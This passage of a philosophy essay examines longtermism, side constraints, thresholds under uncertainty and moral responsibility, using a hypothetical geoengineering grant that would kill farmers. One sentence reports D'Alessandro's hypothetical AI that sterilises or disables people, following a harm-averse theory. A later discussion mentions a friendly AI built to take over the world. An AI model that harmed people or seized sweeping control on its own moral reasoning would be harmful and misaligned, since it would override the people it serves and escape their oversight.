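The sixth premise may be the weakest. If an earthquake throws you onto another person and you stay there until she suffocates, you have done more than let her die. Under a test proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a person makes something happen, rather than letting it happen, if only a few of the things he could have done would have led to it. Few of the ways to spend an afternoon involve sitting perfectly still, and the exact future that follows depends on the person doing so. By Bennett's test, the man on the sofa makes the future happen as much as the shopper does, so he gains nothing by staying there.

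MacAskill and Mogensen answer that a whole history can depend on someone's stillness even if no single event in it does. They also note that many philosophers reject Bennett's test for other reasons. But they admit they are not fully confident that the argument recommends immobility. If it doesn't, they suspect it recommends something almost as bad, such as living without plans and giving in to every impulse.

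### Escaping by serving the future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a response that keeps the premises about harm but questions another assumption in the case for staying still, that whatever a person hopes to achieve by moving is small compared with the indirect harms. This assumption holds for buying milk and even for saving one child, but it may not hold for preventing a pandemic that would end humanity, since the expected benefits would then be on the same scale as the harms. According to Southan's *Summary* of the paper, the response also requires that a large enough benefit can justify doing some harm, and that tireless work on the long-run future is the only reliable way to produce a benefit that large.

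The escape covers only acts that serve this purpose, so seeing a film remains forbidden unless it somehow helps one work for posterity. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that this is extraordinarily demanding, but they say that consequentialism is just as demanding, and they have never found that a convincing objection to it. People who believe in constraints would have to stop raising that objection. Strictly, the argument doesn't establish a duty to help the future. It leaves a person free to choose between a life of service and a life of doing almost nothing, and people are pushed towards the first because the second is unattractive.

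Even this conclusion is doubtful. Anyone who helps humanity survive for another million years will be among the causes of everything that people suffer and enjoy in that time. Suppose this future contains three units of benefit for every two of harm. A consequentialist would favor it, since its net value is 3 − 2 = 1. But if harm that one does counts double, preventing extinction is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and would be wrong.

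The ratio of benefit to harm matters a great deal here, because if the person sits still there may be no later people to benefit. It made no difference in the supermarket case, where much the same benefits would have come to people anyway. Because harm counts double, five units of benefit and two of harm make the work worth 5 − 4 = 1, so it could be permissible. But nobody knows what the ratio will be over a million years, and the expected harm must also include futures dominated by cruelty on a vast scale, which can happen only if humanity survives. MacAskill and Mogensen give no reason to think that the benefits would be more than twice the harms.

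They could reply that a person who prevents a pandemic is not answerable for every crime committed in the centuries that follow. This is a natural reply, but if such remote harms don't count against the rescuer, they don't count against the shopper either, and the problem of paralysis never arises.

The way out also requires a person to know which acts will improve the distant future. According to the fifth premise, people lack this knowledge about everyday acts, and complex cluelessness makes it doubtful for many attempts to reduce existential risk. The donor who couldn't tell a 51 per cent chance of success from a 49 per cent chance cannot claim an expected benefit large enough to outweigh anything. Searching for asteroids would probably meet the requirement. It is uncertain whether most other careers in the field would, and under these premises someone who is uncertain should stay at home.

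Avoiding harm can conflict with preserving humanity even when an act's chance effects on traffic are set aside. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, accepts Unruh's answer to the Paralysis Argument but finds other ways harm-averse theories can favour extinction. Having a child brings about both pains and pleasures. If a harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and an ordinary life doesn't meet that standard, then having children is wrong. If everyone complied, humanity would die out within about a century. The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion, but he assumed that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro notes that the harm-averse argument needs only the weaker claim that the good in most lives doesn't outweigh the bad by a wide enough margin.

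It isn't clear that Unruh's proposal blocks this argument, since a parent can be almost certain that the child will suffer some harm, while a child who is never conceived runs no risk. D'Alessandro expects that most people who found that their favourite theory led towards extinction would take that as strong evidence against it. An AI system built to follow the theory might not, and he describes one that sterilises or disables people so that nobody can later use the system to help create vast numbers of new lives.

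## How much of the future is one person responsible for?

A person who stops a pandemic is surely not responsible for every crime the survivors' descendants commit. It is harder to say what he is responsible for. Some people think he is responsible only for his own conduct, and others for everything he could have changed.

### Weber's two ethics

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture to students in Munich, the sociologist Max Weber contrasted two ways of answering the question. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what he believes is right and leaves the results to God or the world. Weber's example is a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved when shown that his action will help his enemies and make life harder for his own class. If things go badly, he blames other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid.

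Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the results they could foresee. Weber adds that such a person must allow for people's ordinary failings and has no right to assume people will be good. So if a plan fails because some officials lied about the harvest, the planner can't put all the blame on them.

Weber's ethic of responsibility does not oppose consequentialism. A politician who follows it accepts that if he fails to resist evil by force, he is responsible when evil wins. But Weber was not a consequentialist, because he thought no ethics could settle when a good end justifies a dangerous means.

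Weber thought neither ethic was enough by itself. People who act on conviction alone ought to reject every dangerous means, but he had often seen them preach love against violence and then call for one last violent act to end violence. Army officers had likewise told their men before every offensive that it would be the last. This should make anyone who believes that a single drastic act could make humanity safe for good uncomfortable.

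A politician who only calculates results has a different problem, Weber says, because without a cause he believes in, even his greatest successes will be empty. Weber most admired the person who feels the full weight of the consequences and still, at some point, says "Here I stand; I can do no other." He doesn't say where that point lies, so two responsible politicians could stop at different places. His advice wouldn't settle whether the foundation's staff should fund the cooling programme, but if they took it, they would accept that they must answer for the farmers' deaths if they fund it and for the extra warming if they don't.

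### George and Jim

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that consequentialists hold people responsible for too much. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J.J.C. Smart, he argued that if only outcomes matter, a person must be just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he brings about himself. Williams called this negative responsibility, and he tested it on two cases.

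George is a chemist in poor health who cannot find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons. But if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably advance the research faster.

Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people, picked at random, to discourage protest. The captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one of the prisoners himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The prisoners and the other villagers are begging Jim to accept.

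A utilitarian would say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and that both answers are obvious. Williams thinks the answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. Even in Jim's case, he objects that utilitarians reach their answer too easily, by a calculation in which it makes no difference who does the killing.

If Jim refuses, twenty people will die, but Pedro will have killed them. Jim could have prevented that, but he doesn't make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. Williams rests his case on whose projects are involved, not on the difference between acting and doing nothing, which he considers too unclear to settle hard cases. For a utilitarian, other people's plans, including wicked ones, determine what George and Jim must do. George would have to abandon a conviction he may have built his life around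 as soon as somebody else's plans meant that abandoning it would lead to a better outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

Someone can agree that Jim should shoot without approving of the cooling programme. The person Jim kills would have died anyway, and the prisoners want him to accept the offer, whereas the farmers would otherwise have lived, and nobody has asked whether they agree.

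Williams's argument is compatible with large projects. The commitments he wants to protect include causes such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A scientist who has spent thirty years trying to prevent engineered plagues has as much integrity to lose as George, and Williams gives her no reason to stop, though he does give other people a reason to doubt that they must all drop what they are doing and join her.

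### Keeping one's hands clean

Consequentialists reply that a person who protects his integrity in this way may be putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented most of the deaths. Williams admits that the accusation of squeamishness is powerful, and that the prisoners rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity. But he denies that the accusation is an argument. Anyone who makes it is inviting Jim to treat his horror at killing as an unpleasant feeling, when Jim regards it as a sign that killing is wrong. It is still an open question whether Jim is right about that.

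A utilitarian might try to accommodate Williams's objection by including Jim's guilt in the calculation. The guilt would count for very little against nineteen lives, and Williams argues that a consistent utilitarian should give it no weight at all. If most people in a country were so prejudiced that they hated the sight of a harmless minority, counting all unpleasant feelings could justify removing the minority. The utilitarian can avoid this by ignoring feelings that depend on moral views he thinks irrational. But he must then also ignore Jim's guilt, which depends on the belief that the best available act was wrong. If this is right, utilitarians cannot account for integrity by treating its loss as one more bad consequence.

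The philosopher Jonathan Glover used the phrase "moral self-indulgence" when discussing these issues in 1975, and Williams took it up in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. Whether the accusation is fair seems to depend on whom the person is thinking about. Jim may be thinking about the man if he refuses because he can't shoot someone who has done nothing, but if he wants to be someone who has never killed, he is thinking about himself, and the prisoners could fairly resent it. A trustee of the foundation might likewise vote against the programme for the farmers' sake, or to keep her name out of the newspapers.

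Integrity may also demand more of people than Williams's readers tend to assume. Ashford (2000) argues in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* that a conception of integrity worth valuing commits people, as the world now is, to extremely demanding obligations, even on Williams's own account of morality. It is hard to see how someone who sincerely cares about strangers could preserve his integrity by ignoring deaths he could easily prevent. Philosophers also disagree about what Williams's objection is. *Williams's integrity objection as a psychological problem* describes it as a large part of why utilitarianism is unpopular among moral philosophers, but difficult to make precise.

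Mason suggests how a consequentialist could accept part of it. The captain has made it plainly unreasonable for Jim to refuse, and has thereby taken over Jim's will. Jim is therefore not responsible for the death, even if he fires the shot. Mason concludes that refusing would be unreasonable but not wrong, since a theory of right action does not apply to a person whose agency someone else has overridden. Her solution requires a coercer. A warming climate has no will to impose on anyone, so the foundation's staff cannot use her solution to disclaim responsibility for the farmers.

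### Heroic responsibility

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized a view on which one person is responsible for even more. It comes from a chapter of his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* that was published by the end of 2012. In it, Hermione has been trying to protect other girls from violence at school, and she thinks she has done her duty once she tells a teacher. Harry tells her that whatever happens will be her fault, and that it is no excuse to have followed the rules, left things to the person in charge, or even tried her best. *Heroic Responsibility*, a page on a discussion site for people interested in Yudkowsky's ideas, defines the notion as a responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others.

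Harry's view goes beyond negative responsibility. A consequentialist who judges acts by their foreseeable results can say Hermione acted well if she had good reason to think the teacher would stop the violence. Harry would still hold her responsible if the teacher failed.

Harry's view is false as a claim about blame. If someone beats up a girl whom Hermione has done everything possible to protect, the attacker is at fault. The view makes more sense as a description of an attitude. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quote a reader who thinks it hardly matters whose fault something was, and that responsibility is about what you are willing to do. On this reading, Hermione should check whether the teacher acted and try something else if the teacher didn't. A researcher who warns the government about a dangerous pathogen and hears nothing for a month should ring again. This is good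 advice, and people can follow it without believing that everything is their fault.

### From responsibility to control

Ben Hoffman, who used to work for the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks this whole outlook does great harm. In *Against responsibility* (2017), he argues that many effective altruists have come to feel responsible for the future of the universe, and that this leads them to treat other people badly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

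1. In practice, these people believe that each of them is personally responsible for everything that happens.
2. People try to control what they are responsible for, so someone responsible for everything will try to control everything.
3. Someone who gives up his own coffee because the money would do more good elsewhere has no principled reason to respect other people's claims to their money. If Alice gives to a charity for sick puppies, her money would do more good in his hands.
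4. The best plan therefore seems to be to gain control first, or help a better candidate gain it, and then use it for everyone's benefit.
5. People with quite different goals will also want control, so they will all be opponents. Other people's independent judgement becomes an obstacle, and it becomes tempting to withhold information from them or tell them simplified stories.
6. Hardly anyone wins such a contest. What these people actually do to the world therefore depends on the methods they used while trying to win, and hardly at all on what they meant to do afterwards.

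Hoffman thinks well-meaning people could not recognise one another and share control, because anyone can claim to be seeking power for the greater good. Roman emperors who divided the empire often chose close relatives to rule the other half, yet the two halves acted as rivals as often as allies. He also describes people who are paralysed by feeling responsible for everything. They become anxious and want someone to tell them how much is enough, which suits people who want to be in charge.

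The third step is a moral argument that works only against people who reject side constraints. Someone who accepts such constraints can give away her own coffee money and still deny that she may take Alice's.

The second step is a claim about how people behave, and it isn't true of everyone. A father who feels responsible for his grown daughter's happiness may see that she will be happier if he lets her make her own decisions. If seeking control is as wasteful as Hoffman says, anyone who is responsible for everything is responsible for that waste too, and should often share information and leave decisions to others. Hoffman would probably welcome this. He wants a moral theory in which consequences still matter and other people count as moral agents, and one of his readers replied that rule consequentialism is already such a theory. Hoffman also thinks that minimising one's impact on the world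 would be a mistake, though for now he considers it a useful correction.

Hoffman's argument therefore suggests that people who believe they are responsible for everything are likely to act badly, but it does not refute the belief. His evidence is mainly what he has seen around him. Two figures from GiveWell are the nearest thing to a measurement. About a quarter of the donations it influenced would otherwise have gone to other charities in poor countries, and another quarter to charities in rich ones, so not all the money should be counted as a gain. But GiveWell published these figures itself, which an organisation bent on hiding information would be unlikely to do, and Hoffman acknowledges that it is unusually open.

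### Counting the same lives three times

Hoffman also argues that not everyone can be responsible for everything, because this would count the same results many times over. Suppose three donors each pay a third of the cost of a project that will save 300 people, and the project will fail if any of them pulls out. Each can truthfully say that 300 people would have died without her donation. Their claims add up to 900 lives saved, even though only 300 people were in danger.

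Hoffman uses the example of matching gifts in *Matching donation fundraisers can be harmfully dishonest*. Alice promises to match the next dollar that a charity receives, and Bob gives a dollar because of her promise. Each claims to have raised $2, for a total of $4, but the charity has only $2. He shows that this double counting can do harm. Carl and Denise each plan to give $1 to a charity that does three units of good per dollar. A second charity, which does only two units per dollar, persuades Carl to offer a match. Carl and Denise now each expect to move $2 and do four units of good, so they both switch. Their gifts do four units of good in total instead of six.

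Carl's mistake was to forget what Denise would have done with her dollar. Jeff Kaufman, in *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, says that donors should ask how the world will differ depending on whether they give. By that test, all three donors in the first example are right to say 300, and the only error is to add their claims together. Shares of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. If three people push a car off a cliff with the driver inside, and all three were needed to move it, each is fully guilty of the one murder.

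Even correct claims can lead a group to a worse result, however. Suppose that each of the three donors could save 150 people by herself. If each assumes that the other two will fund the joint project, she will compare 300 lives with 150 and join them. Together they will save 300 people, when they could have saved 450 separately. Dividing the credit equally would have given the right answer here, since each donor's share of the joint project is 100 lives, fewer than the 150 she could save alone. But if two of them have already paid and can't get their money back, dividing the credit would lead the third to save 150 people instead of 300.

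The right way to count therefore depends on which decisions are still open, and the donors can find that out only by talking to each other. This supports Hoffman's view that people do better when they treat others as fellow agents, without relying on anyone's impressions of effective altruists. Similarly, the engineers who design the aircraft and the governments that allow the flights could claim the same 7.2 million lives as the foundation. If others must also spend money on the programme, the foundation's staff would be wrong to compare the whole benefit with their own $200 million alone.

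### Did heroes start the race?

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that heroic responsibility helped create a much larger danger. Several companies are racing to build superintelligent AI without the consent of the people it will affect, and each thinks or says this is justified because it is trying to save the world. George's colleague made a similar argument when he warned that a keener man would take the job. If every company reasons this way, each becomes a rival the others feel they have to beat.

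Wei Dai argues that people cannot easily overcome their biases, so societies limit the damage with boards, courts and rules about consent. Someone who believes he is still responsible when another person is in charge may ignore these limits when they get in his way. Those who praised his attitude will then find it awkward to criticise him. If destroying is easier than helping, a few heroes with bad values or bad judgement could undo the work of many good ones.

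In the discussion that followed, one participant replied that the leaders of these companies are seeking power, which is different from taking responsibility. Someone who feels responsible for a problem keeps working on it after it goes out of fashion and turns down power that wouldn't help solve it, while someone who wants power changes causes when the rewards move elsewhere. The participant also recommended narrow kinds of power. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped monitor missile warnings, had great influence over one kind of decision and very little over anything else. A billionaire can do almost anything with his money, so many people have a reason to manipulate him.

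Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference, and whether it would matter if power corrupts most people in the end. The signs can take years to appear, and an ambitious person could fake some of them. Wei Dai also pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had first proposed building a friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe, which is a very broad kind of power.

Others defended Yudkowsky by noting that he has often told people to respect moral rules even when the stakes are enormous. On this view, a hero who cheats or breaks his word has misunderstood the idea. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's position as a whole, but it does not address Wei Dai's worry about what happens when the idea spreads. Harry's speech, in which he says that following the rules is no excuse, is much easier to remember than the qualifications. One participant suggested teaching the idea together with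 a warning against acts that some large group would consider very harmful. Wei Dai replied that nobody has tried this, and that until someone shows it works, it is irresponsible to weaken existing safeguards.

Nobody in the discussion showed that the idea had influenced the founder of any AI company, and one participant doubted that the leaders of the big companies would recognise themselves in it. The prospect of profit might have started the same race anyway. The evidence on the other side is no better. *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, finds no strong evidence that heroic responsibility does more harm than good, and mentions examples of moral courage that turned out well. To learn how often heroic responsibility turns out badly, someone would have to compare people who believe in it with people in similar positions who don't.

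Wei Dai's point about boards and courts doesn't depend on the result of such a study. A founder who is wrong about what will save the world can feel just as responsible for saving it as one who is right, so the strength of the feeling gives others no reason to let him go ahead.

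## Can very high stakes justify breaking a moral constraint?

A founder who respects boards, courts and other people's consent might still ask whether these limits hold when humanity's survival is at stake. Philosophers have argued for decades about a smaller version of this question. If killing an innocent person is so terrible, may someone kill one to prevent several such killings?

### Rights as limits and rights as goals

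In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasted two ways of taking rights seriously. One, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", aims to minimize rights violations, counting serious ones for more. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* illustrates it with a mob that will violate many people's rights unless someone punishes a man known to be innocent. A utilitarian of rights would punish him. Nozick preferred to treat the man's rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to him without setting a goal for the world as a whole.

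According to lecture notes from Pomona College, a sheriff facing the mob has no conflict of duties on Nozick's view. He must not kill the innocent man. He is permitted, but not required, to save the mob's other victims if he can do so without violating a constraint.

In 1982, Samuel Scheffler pressed the obvious objection to moral constraints, which philosophers now call the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the usual name for theories that include such constraints. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) describes a case of this kind. Suppose Anna can stop two other people from each committing a murder, but only by murdering a third person herself. If murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, then by refusing, Anna lets that happen to two people instead of one.

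Saying that Anna must avoid doing wrong herself doesn't do much to explain the constraint against killing. Suppose she has posted poisoned chocolates to two people and now regrets it, but can stop the parcels only by killing the postman. She would then commit one murder instead of two, and most people still think she may not do it.

Nozick's own answer was that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now for their own later benefit, but society is not a single person who bears the harm and gets the benefit. If others sacrifice a man for the general good, he gets nothing back, and his life is the only one he has. But the two people Anna fails to save also have only one life each. The argument may also imply that five deaths are no worse than one, if it means nobody may add up harms to different people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, there would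 then be no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five people towards one, and no reason not to turn it from one towards five.

A different answer appeals to inviolability, the status of being someone whom others may not use for their own ends. An introduction to Nozick by Essential Scholars (2022) traces this status to people's ability to shape their lives by an overall plan, which Nozick thought gave a life its meaning. Frances Kamm and others have developed the idea. If morality let Anna kill one person to save two, everybody would be someone whom others may kill to save a larger number. If morality forbids it, more people may be murdered, but the murderers act wrongly and the victims keep their status. So a constraint can make sense without being a goal. It is less clear why people should want this status so much, since each of them would have a better chance of being rescued if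 morality let Anna kill.

Eric Mack defends Nozick's constraints from another starting point in *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005). Most people accept a personal prerogative, which is a permission to refuse some sacrifices that would make the world better. Mack then argues that other people may not override that refusal, even for the overall good. This seems reasonable, because permission to keep both your kidneys is worth little if a surgeon may take one anyway. But prerogatives seem to weaken as the stakes rise. You may refuse to give up a holiday for a stranger's comfort, but probably not when giving it up would save a city. If constraints rest on prerogatives, they might also weaken as the stakes rise.

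### Where a constraint gives way

Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether side constraints hold even when breaking one would avert a catastrophe. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Rawling, in *Deontology*, contrasts absolute constraints with threshold constraints, which apply only until enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore is the best-known defender of threshold constraints, and his view is called threshold deontology. For example, an officer might be able to find a hidden nuclear bomb only by torturing an innocent person. If the threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, the officer may not do it to save two people but may do it to save a thousand.

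The threshold may be the same for every wrong or rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes far more to justify stepping on a baby than on a snail. The second version seems more sensible, but it makes the view harder to distinguish from consequentialism. If killing someone counts a million times as much as failing to save someone, a person who simply weighs the two will kill one person to save more than a million. A consequentialist who gave that much extra weight to the agent's own actions would reach the same verdicts.

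In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Larry Alexander (2000) argues that any number of lives at which consequentialist principles override the others is arbitrary. He asks why it should be a thousand and not nine hundred or two thousand. He also shows that a threshold has odd implications for cases just below it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and the bomb threatens 999 people. The officer must let them all die rather than torture his prisoner. But if he drags one more person into the city, he may torture the prisoner and save everybody, including the person he dragged in.

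A defender can reply that the officer may not count people he endangered to reach the threshold. This answers the case in which he drags someone in, but not the case in which a tourist wanders into the city by chance, bringing the total to the threshold and so saving the other 999. A vague threshold would make the change less sudden. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. So the lack of an exact number doesn't show that there is no threshold, although it leaves officials without an answer in cases near it.

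Moore replies to Alexander in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), arguing that the charge of arbitrariness depends on a more basic question about how moral constraints work. If a constraint is a very strong reason that competes with others, we should expect that enough lives at stake would outweigh it. It is much harder to explain why good results should start to count again at some point if a constraint works by excluding appeals to them.

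Bernard Williams thought that in cases of moral horror people are beyond morality and simply act. That may describe an officer with ten minutes to find a bomb, but it doesn't help a foundation whose staff have years to decide.

### From what is best to what is required

Greaves and MacAskill appeal to high stakes for a different purpose. They want to show that people ought to do what is best for the far future even if consequentialism is false. Their stakes-sensitivity argument runs as follows:

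1. Suppose that a great deal of value depends on a decision, that no serious side constraint stands in the way, and that any personal prerogatives are small by comparison. Then one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today, such as where to donate and which career to choose, are like this.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

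If they are also right that any such option is close to the best for the far future, people are required to choose accordingly. In support of the first premise, they mention Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, which strikes most people as insensitive to the stakes. In wartime, too, people lose ordinary prerogatives such as buying luxuries or living with their families. The premise is modest, since it allows that torture might always be wrong and that a parent might always be permitted to save her own child.

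In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) notes that the requirement might cover only donations and other altruistic efforts, where it does not conflict with common non-consequentialist principles. Critics who think this argument requires people to kill for the sake of the future have therefore misread it.

For the same reason, the argument gives the foundation little help. If causing the farmers' deaths violates a serious constraint, the first premise doesn't apply. If the deaths don't count as a serious violation because they are a side effect, the argument may support the grant. Someone has to decide which harms count as serious violations before applying the argument.

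Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the long-term good could justify atrocities such as the guillotine, and they answer no. They think absolute or nearly absolute constraints are more plausible for such serious wrongs, or at least that a better expected outcome isn't enough to justify committing them. They don't say what else would be needed.

The first premise is also open to doubt where no constraint is involved. Mogensen uses a well-known case against an earlier version of it. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many people think you ought to rescue him however many viewers there are. Yet with enough viewers, their total enjoyment seems to outweigh his pain. Mogensen supports this with a chain of comparisons in which each step relieves many more people of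 a slightly smaller misfortune. Each step is an improvement, so the end of the chain, where millions of viewers enjoy the match, is better than the beginning. If he is right, you ought to rescue Jones even though that outcome is worse and a great deal is at stake.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that tiny benefits to each of many people can create duties. By fighting in the Second World War, a Briton would have improved any other person's prospects only very slightly, yet he may have been required to fight. They concede that nobody in their examples passes up a chance to save many identified people. But Mogensen doesn't think the Jones case defeats longtermism. No one would save a single patient instead of vaccinating a whole population and saving millions, even if each person's chance of benefiting from the vaccine was minute. He thinks a greater difficulty is that efforts to improve the future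 change who will exist.

### One death for a tiny chance of 10¹⁶ lives

Thresholds are usually stated for cases in which everyone knows what will happen. Suppose someone believes that killing one innocent person is justified if it is certain to save a million others. He could now take an action that will kill one person and has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives lost in such a catastrophe, the action would save 100 million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

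If the threshold is a number of expected lives saved, he has passed it a hundred times over, and the constraint no longer applies. If the rescue must also be likely to succeed, the constraint still applies, because he will almost certainly kill someone and save nobody. His original belief gives him no reason to accept one version of the threshold over the other.

Both views have awkward results. If expected lives count, a chance as low as one in ten billion would be enough to justify breaking the constraint (10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰), so it would protect hardly anyone from a planner whose estimate of the future population was large enough. If the rescue must be likely, a government would not be allowed to cause a single death to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction, even though doing so would save an expected 80 million people now alive.

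Requiring a likely rescue can also permit more killing than it prevents. Imagine a hundred million such acts, each killing a different person and each with an independent chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^100,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The rule forbids each act by itself but would permit all of them as a single plan, because the plan would probably secure 10¹⁶ lives, a hundred million for every person killed. To avoid this result, a defender of the rule has to apply the test to each victim separately and ask whether that person's death would probably make the difference.

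The choice between the two readings relates to a wider dispute about tiny probabilities of vast value. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that whether to put the near term or the long term first might depend on how much weight such probabilities get. Letting them dominate a decision is known as fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If the effect is proportional, a gift of $10,000 would reduce it by one in a hundred billion (their paper says one in ten billion). They doubt that any sensible everyday decision depends on chances that small. But the chances facing a whole society are much larger, and they suspect that people's intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable. They tentatively conclude that the worry does not undermine their case.

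Ignoring tiny probabilities also causes a problem. Suppose you are certain to save a million people, and someone offers you a 99 per cent chance of saving two million instead. You accept, and they offer to double the number again for another 1 per cent cut in the probability. Each swap looks good, but after about 1,830 of them your chance of saving anybody is one in a hundred million. To avoid this, you have to turn down one of the swaps, and it is hard to say which.

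This argument is about which prospect is better, and someone could accept it and still hold that the constraint applies. A donor who backs a remote chance risks only money. The person to be killed can object that he will certainly die and that almost certainly nobody will benefit. That objection does not depend on how many people would benefit in the unlikely case.

The choice of threshold matters for the cooling programme. Ten thousand deaths against 7.2 million lives saved is 720 lives for each death, far short of a million. Counting the hundred trillion future people raises the expected number of lives saved to 90 billion, or nine million for each death, which is enough. But whether or not future people are counted, the programme doesn't offer a likely rescue. Even if all goes well, it lowers the risk of extinction by only 0.2 of a percentage point, so it will almost certainly make no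 difference to whether humanity survives.

### When an act only might wrong someone

It may also be uncertain whether an act would break a constraint at all. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise this as a problem for absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Nobody can tell whether he means to kill them or has no idea that they are there. If he means to kill them, shooting him is a legitimate defence of the ten. If he has no idea that they are there, he is innocent, and the absolutist says that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person.

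An absolutist could forbid shooting whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, but the same rule would stop courts from punishing anyone, since no verdict is completely certain. The natural alternative is to set a limit, such as allowing the shot if the chance of innocence is below 5 per cent. Suppose two skiers on two slopes each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or nearly 8 per cent, so it seems impermissible to shoot both. It is strange that a person could be allowed to do each of two things but forbidden to do both.

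Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individuals, not collections of them. Each skier can demand that nobody shoot him unless his own guilt is sufficiently certain. Both shots meet that demand, and the two skiers do not form a third person who could complain about the 8 per cent. This is persuasive, and it fits Nozick's idea that people are separate. On this view, a court system that convicts 10,000 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of being innocent, need not violate anyone's rights, even though it will punish about a hundred innocent people.

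The reply is rather permissive when applied to large interventions. If the ten thousand deaths from the cooling programme were spread at random over a billion people, each would face a risk of one in 100,000. Someone who sets the limit for each person at one in 10,000 would not object. But the same limit would allow a programme that killed 800,000 people, as long as all eight billion shared the risk equally. A defender of constraints who finds that unacceptable has to count victims as well as look at each person's risk, and then faces the puzzle about the two skiers again.

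Others would discount the constraint by the probability of breaking it. If killing someone for certain is justified only by saving a million lives, a 1 per cent chance of killing someone would require saving ten thousand. This makes everyday risks easier to justify. But anyone who discounts the wrong will find it hard to explain why he doesn't discount the rescue too, and if he does, the one-in-a-hundred-million chance passes the threshold after all. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, offers an alternative to combining restrictions with probabilities. One could, for example, treat imposing a risk of death as a different kind of act from killing, with its own rules for when it is justified, though those rules would still need a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

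### Tests from the ethics of defence

People who write about self-defence and war have long had to decide when killing is permissible under uncertainty. They usually ask more than how many lives it would save:

- **Liability:** has the person lost the usual protection against harm, typically by being responsible for the threat?
- **Necessity:** is there a less harmful way to achieve the same thing?
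- **Prospect of success:** is the harm reasonably likely to achieve its aim?
- **Proportionality:** is the harm small enough in relation to the good it would do?

The person in the worked example has done nothing to bring about the catastrophe, so he isn't liable, and the remaining tests are therefore much stricter. For example, a woman may fight off a murderer even if she will probably lose, because he can't fairly complain about being hurt, but she may not throw a passer-by at him for the same slim chance of saving herself.

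Killing the man probably fails the test of necessity as well. If $10 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, then $10 million would reduce it by one in 100 million, and nobody would have to die. Greaves and MacAskill similarly believe there is almost always a way to achieve about as much long-term good without an atrocity, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. This is plausible for most real decisions, but it doesn't settle what to do if there is no alternative.

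Even if the alternatives have run out, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance still fails any ordinary requirement for a reasonable chance of success. Someone could object that this requirement is part of proportionality, where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit might be enough. That objection reopens the dispute about expected lives, which the ethics of defence doesn't resolve.

The tests give a clearer answer when the threat comes from a particular person. If a scientist is about to release an engineered plague and the police can stop him only by shooting him, he is liable to be killed, and the shot is necessary, likely to work and plainly proportionate. The police can justify it without a threshold of a million lives or an estimate of the future population. A scientist whose careful work carries a remote chance of an accidental leak may have to accept inspections or the closure of his laboratory,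 but he has done nothing that would make him liable to be killed.

The farmers are more like the man in the worked example than like either scientist. They aren't responsible for the danger, and the foundation has to show that it couldn't prevent the catastrophe without harming them. If food aid would save most of those whose harvests fail, running the programme without it would fail the test of necessity, however many future lives the staff counted.

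## Would a careful consequentialist accept the same limits?

The foundation could probably start its programme sooner if the staff hid the forecasts of which farmers will lose their rain. Someone who holds that constraints are basic would object that this wrongs the farmers. A consequentialist may object just as firmly, because people who let themselves lie whenever lying looks useful tend to do more harm than good. Indirect consequentialism is the view that outcomes determine what is right, but people usually get better outcomes by following firm rules than by working out the consequences each time.

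### Two levels of moral thinking

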